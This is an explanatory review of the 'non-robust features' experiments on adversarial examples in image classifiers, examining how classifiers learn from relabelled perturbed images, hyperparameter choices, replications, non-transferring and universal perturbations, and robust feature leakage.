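Researchers normally hold back some labelled images as a validation set, which they use to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training. Images held back from a relabelled set are no use for this. A network that had learned only the shifted labels of D_det would get most of the held-back images right but almost none of the clean ones, because the held-back labels follow the same shifted rule. A network that had learned only a quirk of the source model would also do well on held-back images, whichever rule was used to choose the targets.

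The MIT team reports its CIFAR-10 accuracies at the end of training, because picking the highest accuracy along the way would have required correct labels. If a classifier did better earlier, the published figure understates what it had learned by then. The choice matters most with a robust source model, where clean accuracy fell as training went on.

The team was less strict about the other settings, or at least less explicit. It ran a grid search, which means training a network with every combination of a few options and keeping the best. The options were three learning rates (how far each adjustment moves the weights), two batch sizes (how many images go into each adjustment), an optional tenfold cut in the learning rate, and optional data augmentation, which makes random changes such as flips and crops to the training images. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations for each training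 set. These were the winners:

| Training set | Learning rate | Batch size | Rate cut | Augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, D_rand | 0.01 | 128 | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, D_det | 0.1 | 128 | yes | no |
| Restricted ImageNet, D_rand | 0.01 | 256 | no | no |
| Restricted ImageNet, D_det | 0.05 | 256 | no | no |

Ilyas and colleagues don't say which score they used to choose the best settings, or hyperparameters. By their own argument, accuracy on held-back relabelled images would have been a poor guide. They also present a later check as a safeguard against overfitting to the test set "via hyperparameters", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that clean test accuracy played some part in the choice.

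If the settings were chosen by their test accuracy, luck would have raised the published figures a little. Each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the best of 24 equally good settings would score about a point too high. That hardly matters, because the published scores are 34 and 53 points above chance.

A larger bias could come from real differences between the settings. The learning rate and augmentation can affect whether a network relies on the perturbations or on the visible content. Ranking the settings by clean accuracy would favour those that make it rely on the perturbations, and nobody could have identified those settings from the relabelled images alone. The published figures would then describe the most favourable of 24 settings, and the paper doesn't report the other 23.

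The basic finding holds despite this objection. Picking one of 24 settings conveys at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information about the correct labels, which is far too little to teach a network what ten kinds of object look like. The weights still came entirely from training on relabelled images. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because 63.3 and 43.7 percent may be close to the best this method gives with a ResNet-50, and a typical run might score lower.

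The 19.6-point gap between the two rules on CIFAR-10 reflects different training settings as well as different targets. The D_det classifier trained at ten times the learning rate of the D_rand classifier and without augmentation. If the team chose the settings by clean accuracy, each rule got the settings that suited it best, and identical settings would probably have widened the gap or lowered both scores.

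### A second test set

The safeguard was CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images for the same ten classes. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built it to see whether years of tuning against the original test set had inflated published accuracies. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they selected images using the most common keywords of each CIFAR-10 class, which left ships at 8 percent of the images instead of the original 10 percent. They also made an exactly balanced version with 2,000 images. Less accurate models scored only about 0.3 points higher on it, so the shortage of ships has little effect.

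The MIT team's classifiers scored 55 percent on CIFAR-10.1 after training on D_rand and 44 percent after training on D_det. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. The D_det classifier matched its score on the original test set, which is good evidence that the score did not depend on the particular 10,000 images in that set. The D_rand classifier scored about 8 points lower than on the original test set. Overfitting could explain the drop, but CIFAR-10.1 differs somewhat from the original data, and ordinary classifiers lose accuracy on it too.

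Recht and colleagues found that a straight line predicts a model's CIFAR-10.1 accuracy well from its accuracy on the original test set. Ilyas and colleagues note that both their classifiers did better than this line predicts. We can conclude little from this, because most published CIFAR-10 models are far more accurate than 63 percent, and the line has to be extended to accuracies well below theirs to reach either classifier.

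Testing on CIFAR-10.1 also can't show whether the team chose unusually favourable settings, because settings that make a network learn more from the perturbations would raise its score on any correctly labelled photographs, including new ones.

### Dogs in Restricted ImageNet

The 58 percent baseline for Restricted ImageNet assumes that the test set contains all the available images from the 203 ImageNet classes, which is almost certainly true. The MIT team writes that it will "train and evaluate only on examples corresponding to these classes" and mentions no step to even out the groups. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which introduced the dataset, uses the same classes and also describes no such step.

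The team's software library, robustness, also suggests that Restricted ImageNet's groups were not balanced, since it defines each one by its full range of classes. The library's guide to grouped datasets, *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, offers balanced versions of several other datasets, which cut every group to the size of the smallest, but it offers none for Restricted ImageNet. Balancing it this way would have discarded most of the data. The smallest group, frogs, has only 3 ImageNet classes, so nine equal groups would keep about 27 classes' worth of images out of 203.

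The 203 classes also have equal numbers of test images. Researchers usually test on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images for 1,000 classes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), which groups ImageNet classes in a similar way, has exactly 50 test images for each class. Restricted ImageNet should therefore have 10,150 test images, 5,900 of them dogs.

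Because so many of the images are dogs, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier did on the other eight groups. The D_rand classifier scored 87.9 percent, so even if it recognised every dog, it must have been right on at least 71 percent of the other images. For the D_det classifier, which scored 64.4 percent, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 15 percent, so its overall accuracy doesn't rule out that it labelled nearly everything "dog".

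But a classifier wouldn't learn to do that from D_det, because the dog photographs in it carry another group's label. The paper and the library both list the groups in the order dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab, insect. If the team numbered them in that order, the shift labels dogs as "cats" and insects as "dogs".

Even if the classifier was right on every image of the other eight groups, it must have classified at least 39 percent of the dogs correctly to reach 64.4 percent accuracy. Under this numbering, no dog in its training set was labelled "dog". The only images with that label showed insects, perturbed towards "dog". Perhaps the most striking result in the paper is that the classifier learned to recognise thousands of real dogs from those images.

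The comparison with 58 percent is therefore too strict for D_det. Label frequencies don't favour "dog" under either rule, but a preference for dogs could still have come from the source model, which was trained on far more images of dogs than of any other group. Separate accuracies for the nine groups would show whether it did, but the paper gives only the overall figure. The CIFAR-10 scores don't have this problem, so they are safer evidence.

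### Repetitions by other researchers

Ilyas and colleagues thank the contributors to the *Distill* discussion for replicating and extending the results. One of them, Nakkiran, wrote about perturbations from which models do not learn the class. By 2024 the effect was called "perturbation learning", and *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* treated it as an established fact that needed an explanation.

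More recently, researchers at Scale AI, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike and EleutherAI repeated the experiment, remaking both relabelled sets for CIFAR-10. They published the results in January 2026 in an appendix to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They also repeated the companion experiment, in which an image is altered so that the source model responds to it much as it does to another image.

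| CIFAR-10 training set | Ilyas and colleagues | *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Images that imitate another image | 87.7% | 81.5% |

The D_rand scores are 1.3 points apart, about as close as separate runs of the same experiment could be expected to come. This makes it less likely that the 2019 figure depended on a lucky choice of settings. The repetition's D_det score is 10 points lower than the original, but still well above the 20 percent that a classifier could reach by learning only to tell animals from vehicles. The repetition therefore confirms that the effect exists, though its size is still uncertain.

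Differences in training could explain the lower D_det score. For CIFAR-10, the 2026 group usually trained a ResNet-50 for 200 passes over the data, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 50 passes. The group also augmented the images with flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. The MIT team's grid search selected augmentation for D_rand but not for D_det. Rotating an image or changing its colours may damage a faint pattern more than it damages the shape of a cat, and on D_det, weakening the perturbations makes the model rely more on the misleading visible content. The same damage might reduce accuracy less on D_rand, where the visible content gives the model no competing rule to learn.

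This explanation is a guess, because the attacks may also have differed. The 2026 paper doesn't state a perturbation budget for these two sets. Its main experiments limit the change to each pixel value separately, while the MIT team limited the total L2 distance.

The D_det score seems sensitive to such details, as its collapse in Kumano and colleagues' MNIST experiment suggests. A small change in the strength of the perturbations relative to the visible content can determine which of the two a network learns from D_det, so a single D_det accuracy describes only one combination of dataset, attack and training recipe.

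## Results when the source model or the new network is changed

The accuracies in the main comparison all come from perturbations computed against a standard source model. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both relabelled CIFAR-10 sets with a robust source model, which they had trained to withstand perturbations of up to 0.5. They then trained new classifiers on these sets in the standard way. Accuracy on the clean test set fell sharply:

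| Source model | D_rand | D_det |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| *Guessing* | 10% | 10% |

### Why the robust source model teaches so little

The MIT team's explanation is that a small perturbation rarely changes a robust model's answer, so it can't add much that is characteristic of the target class. The team's measurements fit this. With a budget of 0.5, an attack aimed at any wrong class makes the robust model's correct answer wrong for only about 20 in 100 test images. The relabelling attack must produce one particular class, so it probably succeeded even less often.

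The procedure also keeps images on which the attack failed, so most images in the D_det made with a robust source model probably have a label that the model doesn't predict for them.

Because PGD's steps have a fixed length, the robust-source images can end up as far from the originals as the standard ones do, at a distance of 0.5, and only the added pattern differs. The control therefore rules out the idea that any small gradient-based change with a matching label would teach a network the classes. It would also have exposed some mistakes in the procedure. For example, if correct labels had slipped into the training data, the robust-source scores should have been high as well.

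Measurements in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* help explain why a budget of 0.5 works for one source model and not the other. The researchers looked for the smallest change that altered a CIFAR-10 model's answer, but computed it using four other networks trained in the same way, so the change had to act on patterns that the networks share. Its average L2 length was 0.38 for a standard model and 1.61 for a robust one, and 0.5 lies between the two.

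The lengths varied a lot from image to image, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.81. Their robust model was trained against a different kind of perturbation, which could change every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Such a perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, over three times the limit that the MIT team trained against, so the threshold for the MIT team's robust model is probably below 1.61.

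If the budget is what limits the robust source model, a new network should learn well from that model's images once the budget is removed. The MIT team's companion experiment, in which images are altered to imitate other images with no stated budget, nearly tests this. With a robust source model, the new network reached 85.40 percent clean accuracy, only about two points less than with a standard one. It also gained some robustness, classifying 21.85 percent of test images correctly under attack with ε = 0.5, while the network trained with the standard source model classified none correctly.

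When *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the companion experiment, the images made with a robust source model visibly resembled the class on their label, unlike those made with a standard model. A new network can therefore learn the classes well from a robust model's images if the changes are large enough for people to see, but it isn't learning from images that look mislabelled.

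Work on transfer supports this reading of the control. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), found that perturbations computed against a robust model fool standard classifiers of other architectures more often than perturbations computed against a standard model, though the advantage shrank when the source model was made even more robust. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 models, both convolutional networks and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), and found that attacks computed against the adversarially trained ones transferred better. Its attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, about seven times the change in the relabelled CIFAR-10 sets when that change is spread evenly across pixel values. The scores of 25.2 and 5.8 percent therefore measure what an attack can extract from a robust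 model with a budget of 0.5, and don't show that robust models hold few patterns that other networks can use.

The 25.2 percent score still needs explaining, because it is 15 points above chance. The same source model gave a score below chance on D_det. Faint robust features would produce both results, since they can help a network only when the targets are random. They are therefore a likely source of at least part of the 25.2 percent.

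### Accuracy during training

Ilyas and colleagues also plotted clean test accuracy during training. For the sets made with the robust model, accuracy fell as training went on, so the D_rand classifier must have scored above its final 25.2 percent earlier. The D_det classifier finished at 5.8 percent, below the roughly 10 percent that an untrained network gets, so some decline was unavoidable.

The decline probably has different causes in the two sets. As the D_det network gets better at recognising cats, it labels them "deer" more consistently, so fewer of its answers are correct. In D_rand, the only clue to the label is the weak signal in the robust-source perturbations. The network may learn this signal early, after which it can reduce its training loss only by memorising individual images. Memorised labels don't help with new photographs and may disturb what the network had already learned.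 The training curves are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

### Testing against the shifted labels

A low score on D_det can mean that the classifier learned nothing or that it learned the wrong rule. To tell which, the MIT team also scored the classifier against the shifted test labels for both source models.

When a network trained on D_det is given a clean photograph of a cat, the visible content favours the answer "deer", while any fragile patterns the picture shares with other cat photographs favour "cat". Apart from ordinary mistakes, accuracy on the correct labels therefore measures how often the fragile patterns decide the answer, and accuracy on the shifted labels ("deer" for a cat) measures how often the visible content does.

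Nakkiran ran the same test with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, as both source model and new network. He used one attack with an L2 budget of 2.5 and another that limited the change to each pixel value to 8 levels out of 255 (an L∞ limit). The first two rows below are the MIT team's results and the last two are his:

| Source model and attack | Correct label | Shifted label | Any other label |
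| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-50, L2, ε = 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% | 40.1% |
| Robust ResNet-50, L2, ε = 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% | 28.7% |
| Standard ResNet-18, L2, ε = 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% | 39.5% |
| Standard ResNet-18, L∞, 8 levels | 23.7% | 40.4% | 35.9% |

With the robust source model, the classifier clearly learned the visible content. It recognised most objects and gave them the shifted label used in D_det. With the standard source model, it predicted the correct label more than twice as often as the shifted one. It still predicted the shifted label for 16.2 percent of images, well above the 6.3 percent expected if its mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong labels.

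The 65.5 percent is lower than one might expect. If the robust-source perturbations had contained nothing a network could use, D_det would have been an ordinary training set with every label shifted by one class. A ResNet-50 trained on that should score about 95 percent on shifted labels, as it does on correct labels after ordinary training. The perturbations seem to have lowered the score by about 30 points, although different training settings may account for some of this. The network assigned hardly any of the images that missed the shifted label to their correct class. Perhaps it came to depend partly on patterns that accompanied the labels in training but are missing from clean photographs, or are associated with different classes there. If so, the robust model's perturbations did contain a signal that a network could learn, but it was of little use for recognising real objects.

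In Nakkiran's results, the outcome depends heavily on the attack. Engstrom and colleagues used the MIT team's shifted-label scores to measure whether networks prefer robust or non-robust features, and concluded that they can prefer the non-robust ones. That preference does not always hold. After the L∞ attack, the network gave the shifted label far more often than the correct one, which means it relied more on the visible content. Its 23.7 percent on correct labels is also only a little above the 20 percent that a classifier could get by telling animals from vehicles.

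A larger perturbation doesn't guarantee a better result either. Nakkiran's L2 budget was five times the MIT team's, yet his classifier gave fewer correct labels and more shifted ones. One reason may be that he ran only 10 steps of length 0.5. Reaching the full budget takes five of these, which leaves five to refine the direction, while the MIT team had up to 95. The networks and probably the training settings also differed, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

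### Five architectures for the new network

The effect also occurs with networks other than ResNet-50 and with medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random-target experiment on five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection, using a WideResNet (a residual network with more channels in each layer) as both source model and new network. It argues that a model which beats chance on the original test set must be "exploiting nonrobust features alone". That claim is too strong, because random targets don't rule out help from faint robust features. An experiment with deterministic targets would be more convincing.

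In that study and in Nakkiran's, the source model and the new network have the same architecture. Ilyas and colleagues varied only the new network. They trained five architectures on the D_det set made with a standard ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on the clean test set. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled separate standard classifiers of the same five architectures, trained on ordinary data.

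The two went together. Architectures that learned more from D_det were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled more often. The team had predicted this from its account of transfer. If an architecture tends to pick up the same fragile patterns as a ResNet-50, then changing those patterns should mislead it, and a training set in which they predict the labels should teach it the classes. (Success with several architectures also bears on whether the new classifier merely copies the source model's weights, since networks of different designs can't share a set of weights.)

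The main version of this comparison counts any wrong answer as a successful transfer. The relationship could therefore arise because some architectures are more sensitive to small changes of every kind, which would cause more mistakes on perturbed images and might also help them learn faint patterns faster. At Nakkiran's suggestion, the team repeated the comparison with targeted attacks and counted a success only when the other network gave the intended class. General sensitivity would not often produce one particular wrong answer out of nine. The relationship still held, which makes a shared response to the same patterns a more likely explanation.

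However, five points are too few to show how strong the relationship is. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.9, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for five independent points would run from about 0.09 to 0.99, or from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. If the two rankings matched exactly, that would be reasonable evidence of some relationship among these five architectures, since chance alone would produce such a match once in 120 times. The targeted version doesn't add five new points, because it uses the same architectures.

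The architectures are also not a random sample, and they differ in many ways at once. Accuracy on D_det is sensitive to the training recipe, so differences in score may reflect how easily an architecture trains, or how well the chosen settings suit it, rather than which features it learns.

Varying the attack while keeping the architecture fixed avoids some of these problems. In Nakkiran's experiments, 82.5 percent of the ordinary L2 attacks transferred to a new ResNet-18, making it predict the intended class, compared with 52.1 percent of the L∞ attacks. A network trained on the L2 attacks also labelled more clean images correctly, 33.2 percent against 23.7 percent. This is only one pair of attacks, but the result agrees with the pattern across the five architectures, and differences in network design cannot explain it. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's training set of perturbations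 designed not to transfer falls on the trend line of their plot.

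## Perturbations that fool the source model but do not teach the class

If new networks learn the classes from patterns that many networks share, then a perturbation without those patterns should fool the source model but teach a new network nothing about the classes. Nakkiran tested this in 2019 with perturbations designed to fool only one network. He pictured each PGD step as having two parts, one that adds something typical of the target class and one unrelated to the classes. His method tries to cancel the first part and keep the second.

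### Building a perturbation that does not transfer

Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source model f, then ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. For an image with original class y and target class t, his attack takes PGD steps that lower a combined loss:

L_f(x′, t) + average over i of L_fᵢ(x′, y).

The first term is small when the source model is confident in the target class, and the second is small when the ten other networks are confident in the original class. In the earlier example of a cat with the target "ship", the source model's loss starts at 9.2. If the other networks each give "cat" a probability of 0.99, they each start with a loss of 0.01. Ordinary PGD would remove nearly all of the 9.2, but it might also fool the other networks. If each of them then gave "cat" a probability of only 0.05, the second term would be 3.0. The combined loss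 gets close to zero only if the source model classifies the image as "ship" and the other ten still classify it as "cat".

The second term has little effect on the early steps because the ten networks already classify the photograph correctly and their gradients are small. When the perturbation begins to mislead the networks, the term starts to counteract it.

A linear example with two classes, +1 and −1, shows what this does to shared patterns. Let the source model's weights be s + q, where s is common to all the networks and q is peculiar to this one. The first term pushes the image along t(s + q). Since y = −t, the second pushes it along −t(s + q̄), where q̄ is the average of the other networks' peculiar parts. If the two pushes have equal weight, they add up to

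t(q − q̄),

and s has gone. If the peculiar parts are unrelated and equally long, averaging ten of them leaves q̄ only about a third as long as q, so most of q survives. The step still moves the source model towards t, but it hardly affects an eleventh network, whose own peculiar part is unrelated to q.

Nakkiran's attack behaved much like this on real networks. He counted a transfer as successful when a newly trained ResNet-18, outside the group of ten, gave the target class:

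| Attack | Success on the source model | Success on a new network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% |
| L∞, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% |

His L2 budget was 2.5, compared with the MIT team's 0.5, so these figures don't show that non-transferring perturbations are as easy to find within the smaller budget.

### What a new network learns from them

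Nakkiran then used these perturbations in the deterministic-target experiment. The table sets the results beside his scores for ordinary PGD:

| Attack used for the training set | Correct label | Shifted label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2, PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's method | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| L∞, PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With his perturbations, the new classifiers learned the visible content and called most cats "deer". The L2 comparison is more informative than the L∞ one. In the L∞ runs, unlike in the MIT team's experiment, classifiers trained on ordinary PGD images already relied mostly on the visible content, so his perturbations had less of an effect to remove.

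These low scores on D_det don't prove that the perturbations contain no information about the classes, because the visible content may have outweighed it. Nakkiran's method makes this more likely, because its second term preserves, and may strengthen, the faint patterns of the original class. A perturbed cat labelled "deer" then has both the shape and the fragile patterns of a cat, and both train the network to call cats "deer".

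Random targets avoid this problem, since neither the shape nor the fragile patterns of the original class then predict the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports both versions, using a loss closely based on Nakkiran's:

| CIFAR-10 training set | Ordinary PGD | Non-transferring perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D_rand | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| D_det | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The fall from 62.0 to 11.3 percent is better evidence that these perturbations teach a network almost nothing about real objects than anything in the 2019 exchange. The remaining point or so above chance may come from patterns the method failed to cancel, which the paper concedes are hard to remove completely.

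### The MIT team's reply

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, not that every adversarial example uses them. In a footnote to the revised 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues accept Nakkiran's examples but argue that the existence of such features is enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use. The team also counted Nakkiran's result as support for its account, because if transfer and learning both depend on shared patterns, perturbations that don't transfer should also fail to teach the classes, as his did.

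The first part of the reply is logically correct, since perturbations without useful features can't refute the claim that other perturbations contain them. But the paper's wording invites a broader reading. Its abstract says that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features", and its title says that they are not bugs. If those statements are meant to cover all adversarial examples, Nakkiran's result rules them out.

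The second part also holds up, because the experiment could have had the opposite result, since a perturbation can fail to transfer and still consist entirely of useful features. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, suggest that differences in how much networks use each feature can largely explain cases like Nakkiran's. The paper's *Supplementary Material* (2023) gives a mathematical example, which works as follows with 1,000 faint features.

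Each feature is a random number with variance 1 and mean 0.11y, so each is only slightly informative. Classifier A gives the features weights from 1 to 1,000 in order, and classifier B gives them the same weights in reverse. Both are right more than 99 percent of the time on clean data. An attack on B that reverses the means of the first 500 features leaves B right only about 7 percent of the time, but A is still right about 93 percent of the time because it gives those features little weight.

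This attack mostly fails to transfer, but a new classifier trained on its perturbed examples would learn the class very well. In a training set with random targets, the first 500 features would indicate the new label and the other 500 would be uninformative. The classifier would learn to use the first 500, which identify the class about 99 percent of the time on clean data.

If Nakkiran's perturbations were of this kind, a network trained on them with random targets should have done much better than 11.3 percent. They therefore look like real bugs, not useful features that other networks happen to neglect. (Features that the new network can't learn would also escape this test.)

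### Two target classes in one image

Waseda and colleagues also used relabelled training to study perturbations that make two networks misclassify the same image differently. They added the gradients of two targeted attacks so that one network would classify the perturbed image as, say, a dog and the other as a frog. With a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 (an older convolutional design without shortcut connections), both attacks succeeded on 95.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then made two training sets from the same perturbed images, one labelled with the first network's target class and the other with the second's.

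| Networks attacked | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| | VGG-16's target | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First network's target | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| | Second network's target | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | First network's target | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| | Second network's target | 11.0% | 73.1% |

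In most rows the new networks learned the classes well, whichever label the images had. One small perturbation can therefore contain usable patterns of two wrong classes. Two networks may disagree about a perturbed image because each relies on a different one of these patterns, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the perturbation is a bug.

The two scores near 10 percent are harder to explain. The two VGG-16s in the last pair had the same design and starting weights, so it should make little difference whose target supplies the labels. Yet a new ResNet-18 scored 63.5 percent with one set of labels and 11.0 percent with the other. A training run that went wrong could produce such a gap and may also explain the 10.2 percent, so the two low scores don't show that VGG-16 uses patterns a ResNet-18 can't learn.

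### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Nakkiran had to design an attack to produce bugs reliably, so that work doesn't show how many ordinary PGD produces. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this using four other networks with the same design as the source model. It measures how far their average output moves between the original image and the perturbed one, then divides by the average distance between their outputs for natural images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changes the other networks' output as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it barely affects them. The paper treats a score near 0 as a sign of an "adversarial bug", its term for an adversarial example that doesn't work by adding or removing predictive patterns.

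For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3 percent of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by up to 1 level out of 255. The share fell to 39.6 percent at 3 levels, 14.5 percent at 5 and 0.2 percent at 8. Bugs seem to be common among the smallest successful perturbations. When larger changes are allowed, PGD nearly always changes patterns that the other networks also use.

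The MIT team's L2 budget of 0.5 falls in the range where many perturbations count as bugs by this measure. Changing every value by 1 level gives an L2 length of 0.22, and changing each by 3 levels gives 0.65. The new classifier may therefore have learned little from a fair share of the images in the original relabelled sets, though the proportion may differ because an L2 attack can concentrate its changes on some values.

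The score measures transfer, and the example with 1,000 features shows that transfer and class information do not always occur together. The researchers support the link between them by comparing the two extremes, ordinary PGD and the non-transferring attack. A more direct test would sort ordinary PGD images by score and train a separate network on each group. The paper suggests that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuous spectrum, so any cut-off such as 0.1 is partly arbitrary.

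Another test in the paper separates the two extremes without using other networks. The researchers applied the random augmentations from training to perturbed test images. The source model still gave the target class for 95.1 percent of the ordinary PGD images, but for only 3.9 percent of the non-transferring ones, 85.7 percent of which it returned to their original class. A bug of this kind depends on the exact pixel values, whereas the patterns that teach a network the classes mostly survive augmentation.

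### Where bugs come from, and whether fixing them helps

Nakkiran built an artificial dataset to show how bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can tell them apart even after an attack changes every pixel by almost 0.9. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels. Attacks that changed pixels by only 0.01 then made it misclassify almost all test images. Stopping training after one pass over the data produced a robust classifier. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer sharply between very similar images, which left it open to attack.

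The 2026 paper finds something similar on CIFAR-10, where the loss around bugs changes much more steeply than it does around natural images or feature-based adversarial examples. The researchers therefore tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss for the worst small change to the network's weights and so favours flatter solutions:

| Largest change per pixel value | Attacks scoring below 0.1, standard | Attacks scoring below 0.1, SAM | Accuracy under attack, standard | Accuracy under attack, SAM |
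| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 level | 64.3% | 27.8% | 66.5% | 79.1% |
| 3 levels | 39.6% | 16.2% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| 5 levels | 14.5% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 8 levels | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

SAM made bugs much rarer and helped the model resist the weakest attacks, but the model was as vulnerable as before to attacks of 5 levels or more. Altering the patterns it shared with similar networks took an average L2 change of 0.38, the same as for a standard model. This is good evidence for the MIT team's claim that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples, and it is more direct than any the team could offer in 2019.

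### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to many different images. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed such patterns by lowering the source model's average loss for the target class over a large group of images. When magnified, the patterns often show recognisable pieces of the target class, such as a bird's head, while ordinary adversarial perturbations look meaningless. One might therefore expect a network to learn more from universal perturbations.

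They taught it much less. Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-M10, a balanced set of ten groups with six ImageNet classes each:

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet-M10, L2, ε = 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, L∞, 8 levels | 78.7% | 26.5% |

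Failed attacks can't explain the gap, because the researchers kept only images on which the universal perturbation had fooled the source model. They cut the comparison sets to the same size. The universal perturbations also transferred less often to other networks, which is consistent with the link between transfer and learning.

The useful signal disappears quickly as more images share a perturbation. On ImageNet-M10, accuracy was 74.5 percent with a separate perturbation for each image, 57.1 percent when two images shared one, 34.3 percent with 16 and 19.1 percent with 256. Halving the budget for separate perturbations, from 6 to 3, raised accuracy slightly to 76.6 percent, so the drop probably doesn't happen because images have to split a shared perturbation's budget.

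A repeated pattern may be too easy to recognise. The new network can fit the labels by detecting a few fixed patterns, without learning the many weaker cues that separate the classes in real photographs. Using more patterns per class raised accuracy only marginally, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because patterns computed for the same class tend to look alike.

Universal perturbations may not teach a network any fragile patterns. With deterministic targets, accuracy on ImageNet-M10 reached at most 19.1 percent, which Park and colleagues call well above chance. But if they shifted the labels in the order they list the classes, a network could reach 20 percent from visible content alone, by labelling every animal "bird" and every fruit or mushroom "fungus". In Park and colleagues' favour, a robust model did not react to the universal perturbations, even when the researchers amplified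 them. It probably would have reacted if the patterns were mainly faint robust features.

A perturbation can also dominate the source model's response without teaching much about the class. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared a network's class scores for an image, for a perturbation alone and for the two added together. With a targeted universal perturbation, the combined scores closely followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the image. With an ordinary PGD perturbation, the combined scores were only weakly related to those for the perturbation alone, which suggests that such a perturbation works only with the image it was made for. Yet these image-specific perturbations are the ones that teach a new network the classes well.

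## Whether faint robust features explain the result

The information a perturbation carries about its target class may be robust. An attack that pushes a cat photograph towards "ship" might add a trace of blue background or a long horizontal outline, which people also associate with ships. Researchers call this robust feature leakage. If it explained the whole result, the new classifier would be learning faint versions of ordinary visible patterns, and its accuracy would be poor evidence that useful non-robust features exist.

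### How a faint pattern can teach a class

In the MIT team's cat-and-dog example, the attack raised a robust feature's average agreement with the random labels from 0 to only 0.1, but a linear classifier trained on that feature classified every clean image correctly.

A dataset of 50,000 images is large enough to detect an average of 0.1. If a feature of variance 1 had nothing to do with the labels, chance would typically move its average by about 1/√50,000, or 0.0045, so even an average of 0.02 would stand out. The signal is also much stronger in testing than in training, because the attack shifts the feature by only 0.1, while the feature has its full value of 1 in an image of a real cat.

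But a network might make little use of leaked robust features even where they exist, because standard training can gain far more from non-robust ones. In the earlier example with two linear features, an attack with ε = 0.5 can shift the robust feature by at most 0.1 and the non-robust one by at most 2. When both shifts are at their maximum, the robust feature accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in random labels and the non-robust one for 80 percent.

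### Ten linear features

Goh measured how much a classifier could learn from leakage alone. He took his features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's pixel values for each of the ten classes, and he used these ten sums as features. Because they are linear, he could prove that they are robust without relying on attacks. Each feature had to remain useful for at least one class under any L2 perturbation of up to 0.25. The classifier's prediction also had to stay the same within that distance for at least 80 percent of test images.

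He then trained a new linear model on these ten numbers per image, using the relabelled sets, and tested it on clean images:

| Trained on | D_rand | D_det |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten robust linear features | 23.5% | 6.81% |
| Whole images (the MIT team's ResNet-50) | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| *Guessing* | 10% | 10% |

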